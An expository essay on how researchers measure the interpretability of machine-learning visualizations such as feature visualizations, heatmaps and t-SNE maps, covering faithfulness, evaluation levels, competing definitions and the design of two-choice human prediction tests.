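# Measuring how interpretable a visualization of a machine-learning model is

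## What model visualizations show and what it means to score one

A model visualization is a picture meant to show a person something about a machine-learning model, or about how the model arranges data. Many of these models are neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "horse" through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers, often millions of them, that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples, and nobody can read a rule directly off those numbers. Researchers therefore draw pictures, which they commonly say make the model interpretable. Measuring interpretability means attaching a number to that claim, usually by showing people a picture and recording what they can then predict about the model, how long they take, or how well they think they understand it. Researchers disagree about what "interpretable"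 should mean, and this affects what they measure.

### Three kinds of picture

A unit is one component of a neural network, such as a single neuron or a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image). Its activation is the number it produces for a given input. A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimized to make a chosen unit's activation high. The method in *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without restrictions, the result is fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a real photograph. Practitioners prevent this by blurring the image at each step, by shifting and rotating it slightly so that fragile patterns disappear, or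 by searching only among images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can generate. Using a second network gives the most realistic images, but viewers may be unable to tell what came from the unit and what came from the second network.

Natural exemplars need no optimization. A program runs a large collection of photographs through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and keeps those with the highest values. These are real images, but each also contains much that the unit doesn't respond to.

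One unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, shows how synthetic images and natural exemplars can be used together. Its synthetic image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer could reasonably have concluded that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upward. Fur texture now seemed the better description, and the natural exemplars were broadly consistent with it. They included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

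An attribution heatmap concerns a single decision. It is an overlay marking which parts of an input are said to have driven the model's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heatmaps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score that the model gives to a label, say "horse", and divides that score among the components that fed into it, according to how much each contributed. It then divides each share again, stage by stage, until every pixel $p$ holds a share $R_p$. The shares add up to the original score:

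$$\sum_p R_p = f(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the model's output for the image $\mathbf{x}$. Colouring each pixel by its share gives the heatmap. Other methods treat the model as a sealed box. LIME, as Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, blacks out different patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in output.

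Lapuschkin and colleagues used their method to make heatmaps for two classifiers that both recognized horses well on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The heatmap covered the horse and its rider for a deep neural network, but the lower left corner of the picture for an older kind of classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source. Cutting out the tag considerably lowered the older classifier's score for "horse", and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its classification from "car" to "horse".

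A projection is a two-dimensional scatterplot of data with many more dimensions. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, for example, has several hundred dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Learning Interpretability for Visualizations using Adapted Cox Models through a User Experiment*, made projections of such digits with t-SNE, one of the most widely used projection methods. They asked 40 first-year students which of two projections made it clearer how the computer had placed the digits.

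The t-SNE program first converts distances into affinities. For each point it asks, in effect, how likely every other point is to be its neighbour, and a setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. It then computes similar affinities for a provisional arrangement of the points on the page, and moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets. With $P_{ij}$ for the affinity of points $i$ and $j$ in the original data and $Q_{ij}$ for their affinity on the page, the mismatch is

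$$\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}.$$

The same program can take a network's activations instead of pixel values, and the map then represents how the network arranges the images. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* that analysts often colour the points by class to illustrate how a model tells classes apart.

### Legible pictures and faithful pictures

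Measuring how interpretable a visualization is involves a model (or a dataset, for a map of raw data), a picture of it, and a person looking at the picture. The picture can misrepresent the model, or the person can misunderstand the picture. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies examine whether explanations reflect the model, but hardly any test whether more accurate explanations improve a person's understanding.

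Faithfulness, also called correctness or fidelity in some papers, is how accurately a visualization reflects what the model does. Legibility is how easily a person can draw a definite conclusion from the visualization, whether or not that conclusion is true of the model. Phillips and colleagues make much the same distinction between "Explanation Accuracy" and "Meaningful".

Suppose a network sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous. In the training photographs, every poisonous specimen lay on a white cloth, and the network's answer depends only on the cloth. Suppose also that the heatmap software has a fault and always highlights the mushroom's cap. Everyone who sees the heatmaps concludes within a second that the network classifies mushrooms by their caps. The heatmaps are easy to read, but they misrepresent what the network's answer depends on.

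Real software can produce something similar without any fault in the code. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show a t-SNE map with two distinct clusters drawn from data in which all the points are almost equally far apart. The explanation lies in the formula for the affinities. Before a final averaging step, the affinity of point $j$ to point $i$ is

$$\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

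where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the affinities do not change, and neither do the maps that t-SNE can return. Take two groups with squared distances of 1 within a group and 9 between groups. Add 1,000 throughout, and the figures become 1,001 and 1,009. The groups have all but vanished from the data, yet they stand just as far apart on the page.

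Bergam and colleagues built an impostor of this kind for a real dataset of single-cell measurements. It kept the order of the distances from smallest to largest but lost most of the separation between clusters. The same map could therefore help a reader see which cells are most alike but mislead them about how distinct the groups are. This suggests that faithfulness is better judged for each question than for a picture as a whole.

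*Towards Faithful Graph Visualizations* (Nguyen and Eades, 2017) defines faithfulness for drawings of networks, such as friendships on Facebook, but the idea also applies to visualizations of models. The definition compares three answers to the same question: one extracted perfectly from the data, one extracted perfectly from the picture, and one given by a person who has seen the picture. The picture is faithful for that question if the answers from the data and the picture match. It is what Nguyen and Eades call readable if the person's answer matches the picture's. If the person answers wrongly, we can't tell from that alone whether the picture is unfaithful, unreadable, or both.

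Making a visualization easier to read can make it less faithful, and vice versa. Nguyen and Eades discuss edge bundling, in which software merges neighbouring lines of a cluttered drawing into thick strands. This makes the drawing easier to read, but in their example two networks that differ in almost 10 percent of their links produce identical drawings. A complete printout of a neural network's weights would be perfectly faithful but almost useless to a reader.

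Faithfulness is also separate from the quality of the model. The heatmap that highlighted the source tag was faithful because the classifier did depend on the tag, even though the tag was a bad reason to label the image "horse".

### What researchers record, and who wants the numbers

The most common objective measure is how accurately people can predict the model's behavior. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants a set of reference images for one channel of a network, either synthetic images or natural exemplars. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. The network's recorded activations determine the correct answer, and random guessing is right half the time.

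The same sessions also produced measures of task time (how long a participant takes to answer) and confidence (how sure the participant feels about a particular answer). Borowski and colleagues recorded confidence on a scale from 1 to 3 with each choice and collected subjective impressions of how intuitive the images were. Many studies directly ask participants to rate their own understanding on a questionnaire.

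The information transfer rate combines accuracy with time. It is the mutual information between people's answers and the model's outputs (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), divided by the average response time, and is measured in bits per second. In a balanced two-choice test, a person who is always right conveys one bit per trial, so at four seconds a trial the rate is a quarter of a bit per second. The rate for a person who guesses blindly is zero at any speed.

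These measures can disagree. Viewers of the mushroom heatmaps would be quick and confident, and would probably rate their own understanding highly. Asking them to predict the network's answers would reveal their mistake if the test included a poisonous mushroom growing in grass, which the network would call edible. It might not reveal the mistake if all the test photographs came from the original collection, because anyone who recognizes a poisonous cap would give the same answers as the network on those photographs.

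Researchers who develop visualization methods want interpretability scores so they can compare the methods. Borowski and colleagues point out that no absolute scale of quality exists. Researchers therefore have to compare methods within a study, usually against a simple baseline. In the Borowski study, the baseline was natural exemplars, which outperformed the synthetic images.

Other people need to choose a picture. For example, a t-SNE map changes with its perplexity setting, so an analyst has to pick one map. Bibal and Frénay used their students' choices to fit a formula that scores any map from its measurable properties, such as how well it preserves each point's neighbours. Jeon and colleagues went further and proposed, with some reluctance, that software should select the projection to suit the task. They had reviewed 136 papers and interviewed users and specialists, and concluded that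 published warnings about misreading these maps had not worked.

A score can also be used as a training target, to make the model itself easier to read. For instance, a designer might penalize a model for each additional input feature it uses. This is the most demanding use of a score, because training may raise the score without leaving people better informed.

### Three levels of evaluation

A score needs more or less evidence depending on what its user wants to claim. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that much work on interpretability relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They divided evaluations into three levels, which later authors have widely adopted.

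Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation by having experts use it in a real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the experimenter should have doctors make diagnoses with it and check whether they do better. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by humans are an important baseline. This level gives the most direct evidence, but experts' time is expensive and the result may apply only to that task.

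Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. In Borowski and colleagues' test, for example, participants guess which of two photographs activates a channel. People don't do this in their jobs, but the task isolates an ability that someone who understood the channel ought to have. Experimenters can recruit more people for less money and control the conditions more tightly, but they have to argue that the simplified task preserves what mattered in the real one.

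In functionally-grounded evaluation, a researcher computes a score from a formal definition, such as the number of features in a model or the depth of a decision tree, and uses it as a proxy for an explanation's quality. The evaluation involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the class of model or the penalty, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. According to Baer and colleagues, most machine-learning work relies on computed scores, and user studies are comparatively rare.

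Doshi-Velez and Kim list three kinds of human-grounded experiment. In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. The students who compared digit maps did roughly this, and their answers could not be right or wrong. The other two experiments test simulatability, which Hase and Bansal define in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) as a person's ability to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

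In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. The correct answer is the model's actual output, even when the model is wrong. A participant who understands the older classifier should answer "horse" for the Ferrari with a source tag pasted onto it.

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output for it and an explanation, then reasons about a change to the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask the person what change would produce a different, specified output. Hase and Bansal specify the change and ask the person to predict the new output. Given a tagged photograph of a horse, a participant in Doshi-Velez and Kim's version would have to think of removing the tag. In Hase and Bansal's version, the experimenter says the tag has been removed and the participant only has to predict the classifier's output, which is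 probably easier and certainly simpler to score.

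## Deciding what "interpretable" is to mean

Before building a test, an evaluator has to decide what it should detect, but researchers have often skipped this step. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) found no clear consensus on a definition of interpretability and defined it as the ability to provide explanations in terms that a person can understand. The survey uses "interpretability", "explainability" and "understandability" interchangeably. Other researchers insist on distinguishing these terms, and how they do so affects what an experiment should measure.

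### Several ideas under one word

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that many papers called a model interpretable without defining the term. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several distinct ideas.

Part of the confusion comes from people wanting interpretability for different reasons. The usual performance measures only compare a model's predictions with the right answers. People who also ask for interpretability must have a goal that those measures miss, and Lipton found five such goals in the literature.

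One goal of interpretability is trust, which has several meanings. If it means confidence that the model is usually right, an accuracy figure should be enough. If it means willingness to hand over control, people also need to know which cases the model gets wrong. Another goal is to find clues about causes, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer, that scientists can then test. A third is to know whether the model will still work when conditions change. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This pattern existed in the data because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. The remaining goals are to give a human decision-maker useful information, such as similar past cases,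 and to check that decisions are fair.

A picture can serve one of these goals and be useless for another. The heatmaps that revealed the classifier's reliance on a source tag in horse photographs showed that it might fail on photographs without tags, but they provided no information about horses.

Researchers also disagree about which properties make a model interpretable. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. Transparency can exist at three levels:

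- Simulatability: a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will always arrive at the same solution.

Lipton's simulatability is stricter than Hase and Bansal's, which only requires a person to predict the model's output. Someone might predict a classifier's outputs very well without being able to do any of its arithmetic.

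Most model visualizations count as post-hoc explanations. Lipton's examples include t-SNE maps, images altered to activate chosen units, and heatmaps. The division isn't absolute, though, because a picture of what one unit responds to is also an attempt to explain part of the model.

People often give linear models as the standard example of an interpretable model. Suppose a hospital scores each patient's risk with 5,000 inputs:

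$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{5000}x_{5000},$$

where each $x_i$ is a fact about the patient, each $w_i$ is a weight set by training, and $b$ is a constant. Working out one score by hand takes 5,000 multiplications. At ten seconds each, that's almost 14 hours, so the model isn't simulatable in any useful sense. But it does have algorithmic transparency: under standard conditions, mathematicians can prove that training has a single best solution and that the program will find it.

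Whether the model is decomposable depends on its inputs. If $x_{17}$ is the patient's age in years, $w_{17}$ is the amount that each extra year adds to the score. If an engineer calculated $x_{17}$ from forty laboratory results, the weight has no such simple meaning. Weights can be misleading even for familiar inputs. Lipton points out that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Frail people may be more likely to get vaccinated and more likely to fall ill, so a model that leaves out frailty can make the vaccine look harmful.

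By contrast, a tiny neural network with two inputs and three units between them and the output needs only nine multiplications, a few additions and a simple rule at each unit. A person could work through these in a couple of minutes. But training the network twice from different random starting points may produce two different networks, and there may be no plain description of what each unit does. The network is more interpretable than the linear model if we mean simulatability, but less so if we mean algorithmic transparency.

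Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, extended the comparison to people. A small linear model is simple, but it can't show which processes in the world its predictions depend on. A human decision-maker can often explain this, even though nobody can trace the calculations in the person's brain. Lipton also complained that some papers offered only an attractive visualization as proof of interpretability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which sense of the word they mean, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation also state its objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it.

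### A relation to a reader or a property of the model

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that we shouldn't ask whether a system is interpretable without specifying a person. They define interpretability as the degree to which someone gains and can use the information in a system's explanations and in whatever it reveals about its workings. They distinguish six roles. Creators build or own the system, operators use it directly, and executors make decisions with its help. Decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, data-subjects supplied the personal data for training, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person may have several roles. A judge who consults a program about bail is both operator and executor, the defendant is the decision-subject, and the defendant's lawyers become examiners if there is an appeal.

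This view is most convincing when people's goals conflict. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a better score. The lender may worry that applicants who know this will manipulate the system, for instance by requesting a higher credit limit, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. An auditor wants to know whether the system discriminates. A screen listing the three changes that would most improve an applicant's score could be excellent for the applicant, unwelcome to the lender and nearly useless to the auditor. No single number could measure how interpretable the screen is for all three.

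*Emergent, not Immanent* (2026) takes this relational view further, drawing on the theorist Karen Barad. On this account, an interpretation emerges jointly from the model, the people, the context and the apparatus for interpreting. An experiment would therefore help shape the interpretation it measures. A participant who sees a few reference images and must choose between two photographs may form a different idea of a unit than an engineer who can try any photograph.

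*Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Bibal (2020), calls a model interpretable if a user with a given level of expertise can understand it, through its representation, within a given time. Because this definition depends on the user as well as the model, scores could apply only to the people and settings that produced them. Bibal notes that most measurements, including those in the thesis, avoid this problem by considering only the model's own contribution, so that researchers can analyse interpretability as an "objective property". There is some basis for this, since many people would agree that a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) is more interpretable than a neural network.

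One sensible compromise can be to keep the participants, time limit and task the same and change only the picture. If one kind of picture works better than another for both novices and experts, the evaluator has good grounds for calling it more interpretable without adding "for novices". But this is an empirical result, and it might not hold for another pair of pictures.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) argue that interpretability concerns how well someone can understand or approximate a model's inner workings. They treat it as primarily a feature of the model's form, independent of the data and of scientific knowledge. They use "explainability" for connecting the model's structure to what scientists already know.

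Their main example is Newton's law of gravity,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

which gives the force between two masses at a distance $r$. The law is equally interpretable whether the constant $G$ has its real value or is 1. Someone who got $G$ wrong could still work out from the form of the law that closed orbits exist. Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to description length, roughly the length of the shortest description from which one could reproduce the model. This approach has a real advantage: researchers could compare the structure of two models before anyone draws a picture or recruits a participant.

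But Gambhir and colleagues also call the definition subjective, because the model's designer or user decides what they can interpret. They add that nobody can interpret a model without access to it, however simple it is. Access depends on who is trying to interpret the model, so the definition again depends on the reader.

Scoring form alone creates a bigger problem for anyone evaluating visualizations, because it would generally give two channels in the same layer of a network the same score. The channels have the same form and differ only in their learned numbers, but one may respond to dog fur while its neighbour responds to both cars and cats. People would find the fur channel easier to describe, and feature visualization is largely meant to show them such differences. Gambhir and colleagues could reply that the difference belongs under explainability, since they say that people can interpret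 the features in a network's layers by inspecting them visually and still struggle to connect them to anything physically meaningful. That reply is consistent, but it means that their "interpretability" isn't what most studies of feature visualization try to measure.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a different argument for looking at the model. They hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore well defined. If they are right, faithfulness doesn't depend on who is looking, though legibility still does. The two views are then easier to reconcile, with the relational view applied to legibility and the model-centred view to faithfulness.

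### Judgments and abilities

Interpretability may not need a definition. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) point out that philosophers have failed to find necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday concepts. They cite Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose best-known example is the word "game". Chess, football and solitaire share no single feature that makes them all games, yet people use the word without trouble. Klindt and colleagues therefore determine whether something is interpretable by measuring human judgment.

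This approach also suits projections. Bibal notes that when a program looks for patterns in data without any right answers to learn from, users have to inspect the result and decide whether it makes sense. There is no correct answer for how clear a map of handwritten digits is, so it is natural to ask people which map is clearer, as Bibal and Frénay did with their students.

However, "human judgment" means different things in these two projects. Bibal and Frénay's students stated a preference. Klindt and colleagues rely on experiments that used two-choice tests like Borowski and colleagues', and they built a computed substitute for those experiments. A neuron's score was the percentage of participants who chose correctly, so a participant who found the neuron perfectly clear but chose the wrong image would lower its score. The experiments therefore tested prediction, although Klindt and colleagues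 describe them in terms of judgment and intuition.

Preferences and impressions are weaker evidence of understanding. Lipton warned that designers who optimize explanations to satisfy subjective demands may produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. Wittgenstein's point about games, that people can use a word competently without a definition, doesn't remove this danger, because the majority can still be wrong about whether they have understood a particular network.

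Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to treat understanding as a set of abilities. They wanted a concept that would make sense across disciplines, cover different needs, allow experiments and clarify how understanding helps to achieve goals such as fairness. Their survey of philosophy, psychology, education and other fields led them to six groups of abilities, illustrated by a program that ranks job applicants:

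- Recognizing: knowing that the output "10" means tenth place.
- Assessing: noticing when a ranking is unreasonable or unfair.
- Predicting: anticipating how the program will rank a new applicant.
- Intervening: changing an application, or the program itself, to get a chosen result.
- Explaining: describing what caused a ranking, or how the program's parts produce it.
- Designing: specifying a working system and how its components fit together.

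The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but they don't form a strict hierarchy. Someone may be able to explain how the program reached a ranking but not know enough about the job to assess whether the ranking was appropriate. Not every explanation should be designed to support the most demanding ability. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess the decision, while a developer who wants to remove the discrimination needs to intervene.

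In the terms of this list, forward simulation tests predicting, and so does Hase and Bansal's version of counterfactual simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version tests a form of intervening, because the participant must reason backwards from the result. Two experiments with the same name can therefore measure different abilities.

One objection is that a person may have an ability without understanding. Someone could repeat an explanation without grasping it or guess correctly by luck, especially if the model has only a few possible outputs. Speith and colleagues answer that a lucky guess isn't really a prediction. They recommend asking participants to put explanations in their own words or to predict a range of altered cases. They would also not use self-reports to measure understanding, because people can feel they understand something without having the corresponding abilities. They cite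 a classic experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that participants had systematically overestimated their understanding.

Another objection is that a person may understand a system but be unable to show it, for example because they lack the skill with words to explain it. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture everything philosophers mean by understanding, and that tests of them may be "fallible proxies". They reply that a developer who has to repair an unfair program needs the ability to change it, whatever understanding turns out to be. Of the approaches discussed so far, testing abilities gives an evaluator the clearest instructions, though it produces several scores instead of one.

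### Is the concept needed at all?

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether researchers should be pursuing interpretability. One of Krishnan's two main arguments is that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a technical feature is a correct formal definition of it. For example, counting the nodes in a decision tree can't establish that "interpretable" means having few nodes.

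Krishnan's other argument is that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and may be able to achieve those ends without interpreting the algorithm. In Krishnan's view, people who concentrate on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem.

An engineer working on the horse classifier, for example, might really want to know whether it will work on photographs from new sources. Heatmaps can help, but so can cropping the corners from a thousand photographs and counting how many answers change, or testing the classifier on photographs from elsewhere. If the engineer only compares heatmap methods to find the most interpretable, the comparison will leave out these easier solutions.

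Speith and colleagues agree that no single form of understanding serves every goal, but think it would be premature to drop the concept. Different goals often call for the same ability, so research on that ability can help with all of them. They also point out that a system may satisfy every technical requirement for fairness and still leave a rejected applicant with no way of knowing that it is fair, which understanding can provide. They admit in a footnote that their position may be closer to Krishnan's than it first appears, because they too begin with a goal and ask what people must be able to do to reach it.

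Krishnan's second argument seems largely right for evaluation. If the goal is to detect unwanted shortcuts, the experiment should include some and compare the visualization with other ways of finding them. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation. The argument is weaker when people don't yet know which faults to look for. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues' heatmaps could draw attention to the corner of the picture before anyone had thought of cropping it.

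### Explaining and interpreting

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept that Krishnan's goals might be reached in other ways, but deny that this is a reason to stop defining interpretability. They blame much of the confusion on researchers who treat explaining, understanding and interpreting as the same thing.

Erasmus and colleagues divide an explanation into three parts: the thing to explain, the statements that explain it, and a process that connects them. The process may be, for example, a logical deduction from a general law or a description of how the parts of a mechanism produce a result. On this account, a complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. They discuss a neural network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density. One could explain any of its answers by listing the numbers that represent the image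 and all the network's weights, then deducing the output step by step. This would count as an explanation even though almost nobody could follow it.

Interpretation is what people then do to an explanation to produce another that is more understandable. One way is to explain fewer cases. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, $h(x) = |x|$. If we only want to explain its behaviour for positive inputs, the simpler rule $f(x) = x$ is enough. Another way is to replace a complicated function $f$ with a simpler function $g$ that gives similar outputs, where one measure of the discrepancy is

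$$\int_X \bigl(f(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

LIME does both, because its simple model covers only inputs near the one being explained. Erasmus and colleagues also count heatmaps and feature visualizations as forms of interpretation.

Zerilli (2022) also treats interpretability as a property of an explanation rather than of a system. On either view, it makes sense to ask how interpretable a visualization is, because the picture is at least part of an explanation.

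Some philosophers argue that an explanation must suit its audience, so a list of millions of weights that nobody understands explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they don't understand, and often do so while learning. Whoever is right, their account has two consequences for an evaluator. Interpreting is meant to make something easier to understand, so the experiment needs a comparison, such as participants who see no picture or a simpler one. The new explanation must also keep a definite relation to the old one, for instance by covering some of the same cases or approximating the same outputs. The faulty mushroom heatmaps described earlier are easy to understand but have no such relation to the network's reliance on the white cloth.

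The account doesn't include a measure of "more understandable". Erasmus and colleagues say that understanding depends partly on the individual's psychology and circumstances. They also note that some researchers see little justification for the common assumption that linear functions and decision trees are easier to understand, although some studies with people support it for short rule lists and for linear models with few inputs. To find out whether a picture has made an explanation more understandable, the evaluator again needs to choose people and a task for them.

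### Whether a test can replace a definition

Psychologists face a similar difficulty with properties that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, which they call constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. A consistent measurement can still lack construct validity. For example, an anxiety questionnaire might give the same people the same scores every week but measure their willingness to complain instead of their anxiety.

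A measurement can lack construct validity because it omits part of the concept. For example, a test in which people predict a classifier's answers for ordinary photographs may not show whether they could repair it. A measurement can also include something outside the concept. Suppose a channel responds to the shape of leaves, all the reference images are green, and the correct photograph in each trial is also green. Participants can get every answer right by matching colours, so their score partly measures their ability to do that.

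Researchers can look for evidence of construct validity by comparing measures. If accuracy, speed and self-rated understanding all improved with the same pictures, and people with high scores were also better at finding faults in the model, researchers could reasonably suspect that the scores reflect a common property. If the measures gave conflicting results, either some of them would be poor or they would be measuring different things. An evaluator needs some idea of the concept to know which measures should give similar results. An accuracy score may be a valid measure of how well people predict but a poor measure of how well they design.

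Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, hope that agreeing on a metric will avoid arguments about how to define interpretability, and they propose the information transfer rate. They compare their proposal to the Turing test, which Alan Turing suggested in 1950 as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. In the test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

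Their proposal has some merit. Without a common measure, researchers can't compare results across studies, and philosophers could take a very long time to agree on a definition. Science doesn't always begin with definitions. People made useful thermometers long before physicists had a satisfactory theory of heat. But people came to trust thermometers partly because different instruments could be made to agree with one another and with familiar events such as water freezing. Researchers would need to establish something similar for measures of interpretability, even if they all agreed to use the same one.

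Schmidt and Biessmann also rely on an implicit definition. They start from a substantial theoretical assumption, that "faster and more accurate decisions indicate intuitive understanding". Someone who disagrees, perhaps because careful thought about a difficult model takes time, has no reason to accept their metric. They also require the quality of an interpretability method to be independent of the task, while Tomsett and colleagues expect the value of an explanation to depend on what someone needs it for.

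We can't leave out the concept of interpretability, because a metric alone doesn't rule out cheating. Suppose a visualization printed the model's answer in the corner of each picture. Participants could score extremely well by copying the answer quickly and without error, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Schmidt and Biessmann sensibly don't show participants the model's decisions. That rule is justified because copying an answer isn't what we mean by understanding a model. The metric alone wouldn't justify it, since printing the answers would raise the score.

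The analogy with Turing's game is also weak because Turing's judge can follow up a suspicious reply with a new question, whereas an experimenter with a fixed set of trials can't do the same when a participant finds a shortcut. Even after Turing's proposal, philosophers went on to dispute whether passing would be enough to show that a machine is intelligent. An agreed metric could still be very useful for comparing pictures on one kind of task, but its users would have to name the ability it measures and show that people can't score well without it.

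### What the evaluator should write down

Before collecting any data, the evaluator should write down what people are to understand, who those people are, what they need the understanding for, and which ability will show that they have it. Here are possible answers for three kinds of picture:

| Choice | Synthetic images for one channel | Heatmaps for a horse classifier | A t-SNE map of a digit classifier's activations |
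|---|---|---|---|
| What is to be understood? | Which photographs activate the channel | Whether the classifier relies on anything besides the horse | Which digits the network represents as similar |
| By whom? | Adults with no training in machine learning | The engineer who maintains the classifier | An analyst who knows the digit collection |
| For what? | Choosing between two visualization methods | Deciding whether to retrain the classifier | Deciding which digits need more training examples |
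| Shown by which ability? | Predicting which of two new photographs activates it more | Assessing whether the classifier has a fault | Predicting which digits the network will confuse |

Each answer limits the claims that the evaluator can make later. If lay participants predict a channel's activations well, this doesn't show that an engineer could use the same images to repair the network. The evaluator should also specify the time limit, since Bibal makes time part of the definition, and exactly what participants will see. Bibal distinguishes a model, its representation and the visualization of that representation. A decision tree, for instance, might be represented as a diagram or a list of rules, and the diagram might have large or small nodes and more or less text. Participants may do badly with a tree in tiny print because the print is hard to read.

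Deciding in advance what to do with the result also helps. Gambhir and colleagues recommend this as protection against confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. An engineer might write down that the classifier must be retrained if the heatmaps highlight a source tag in more than one in twenty horse photographs. If they then highlight a tag in one in five, the engineer will find it harder to decide that the tags probably don't matter.

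## Building a test in which people predict the model

Prediction is probably the easiest ability to test, because the experimenter can look up the right answer in the model. For pictures of single units, much of the evidence comes from three studies by overlapping teams. Borowski and colleagues introduced a two-choice test for the channels of GoogLeNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN). The layers of a CNN consist of channels. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict what happens when a patch covers part of a photograph. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked the original question about nine networks.

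### One trial

In a test of the GoogLeNet channel that responds to dog fur, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the channel strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it as little as possible. If these are natural exemplars, the first panel might contain several terriers and perhaps the fur-coloured spoon, and the second might contain bridges and dinner plates. If they are synthetic, the same optimization method produced both panels, by raising the activation for one and lowering it for the other. Two new photographs, called query images, appear in the middle. One activates the channel strongly and the other comes from the bottom of the channel's range, and the participant has to pick the one that activates it strongly.

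Each query image has the numbers 1, 2 and 3 under it. Clicking the 3 under the upper image means "the upper one, and I'm very confident", so a single click records both the choice and the confidence. There is no time limit, but the computer records how long the participant takes and then shows which image was correct.

Participants don't need to know what a channel is. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that a computer program had "favorite images" and asked which of two photographs would be another favorite.

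The researchers sorted 50,000 photographs by how strongly each one activated the channel on average. The strongly activating references and queries came from the top 110, and the weak query came from the bottom 20. Different participants saw different photographs for the same channel, so the channel's score didn't depend on one unusually helpful picture.

The score is the share of correct answers. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction $k$ of the trials and guesses blindly in the rest, the expected accuracy is

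$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2a - 1.$$

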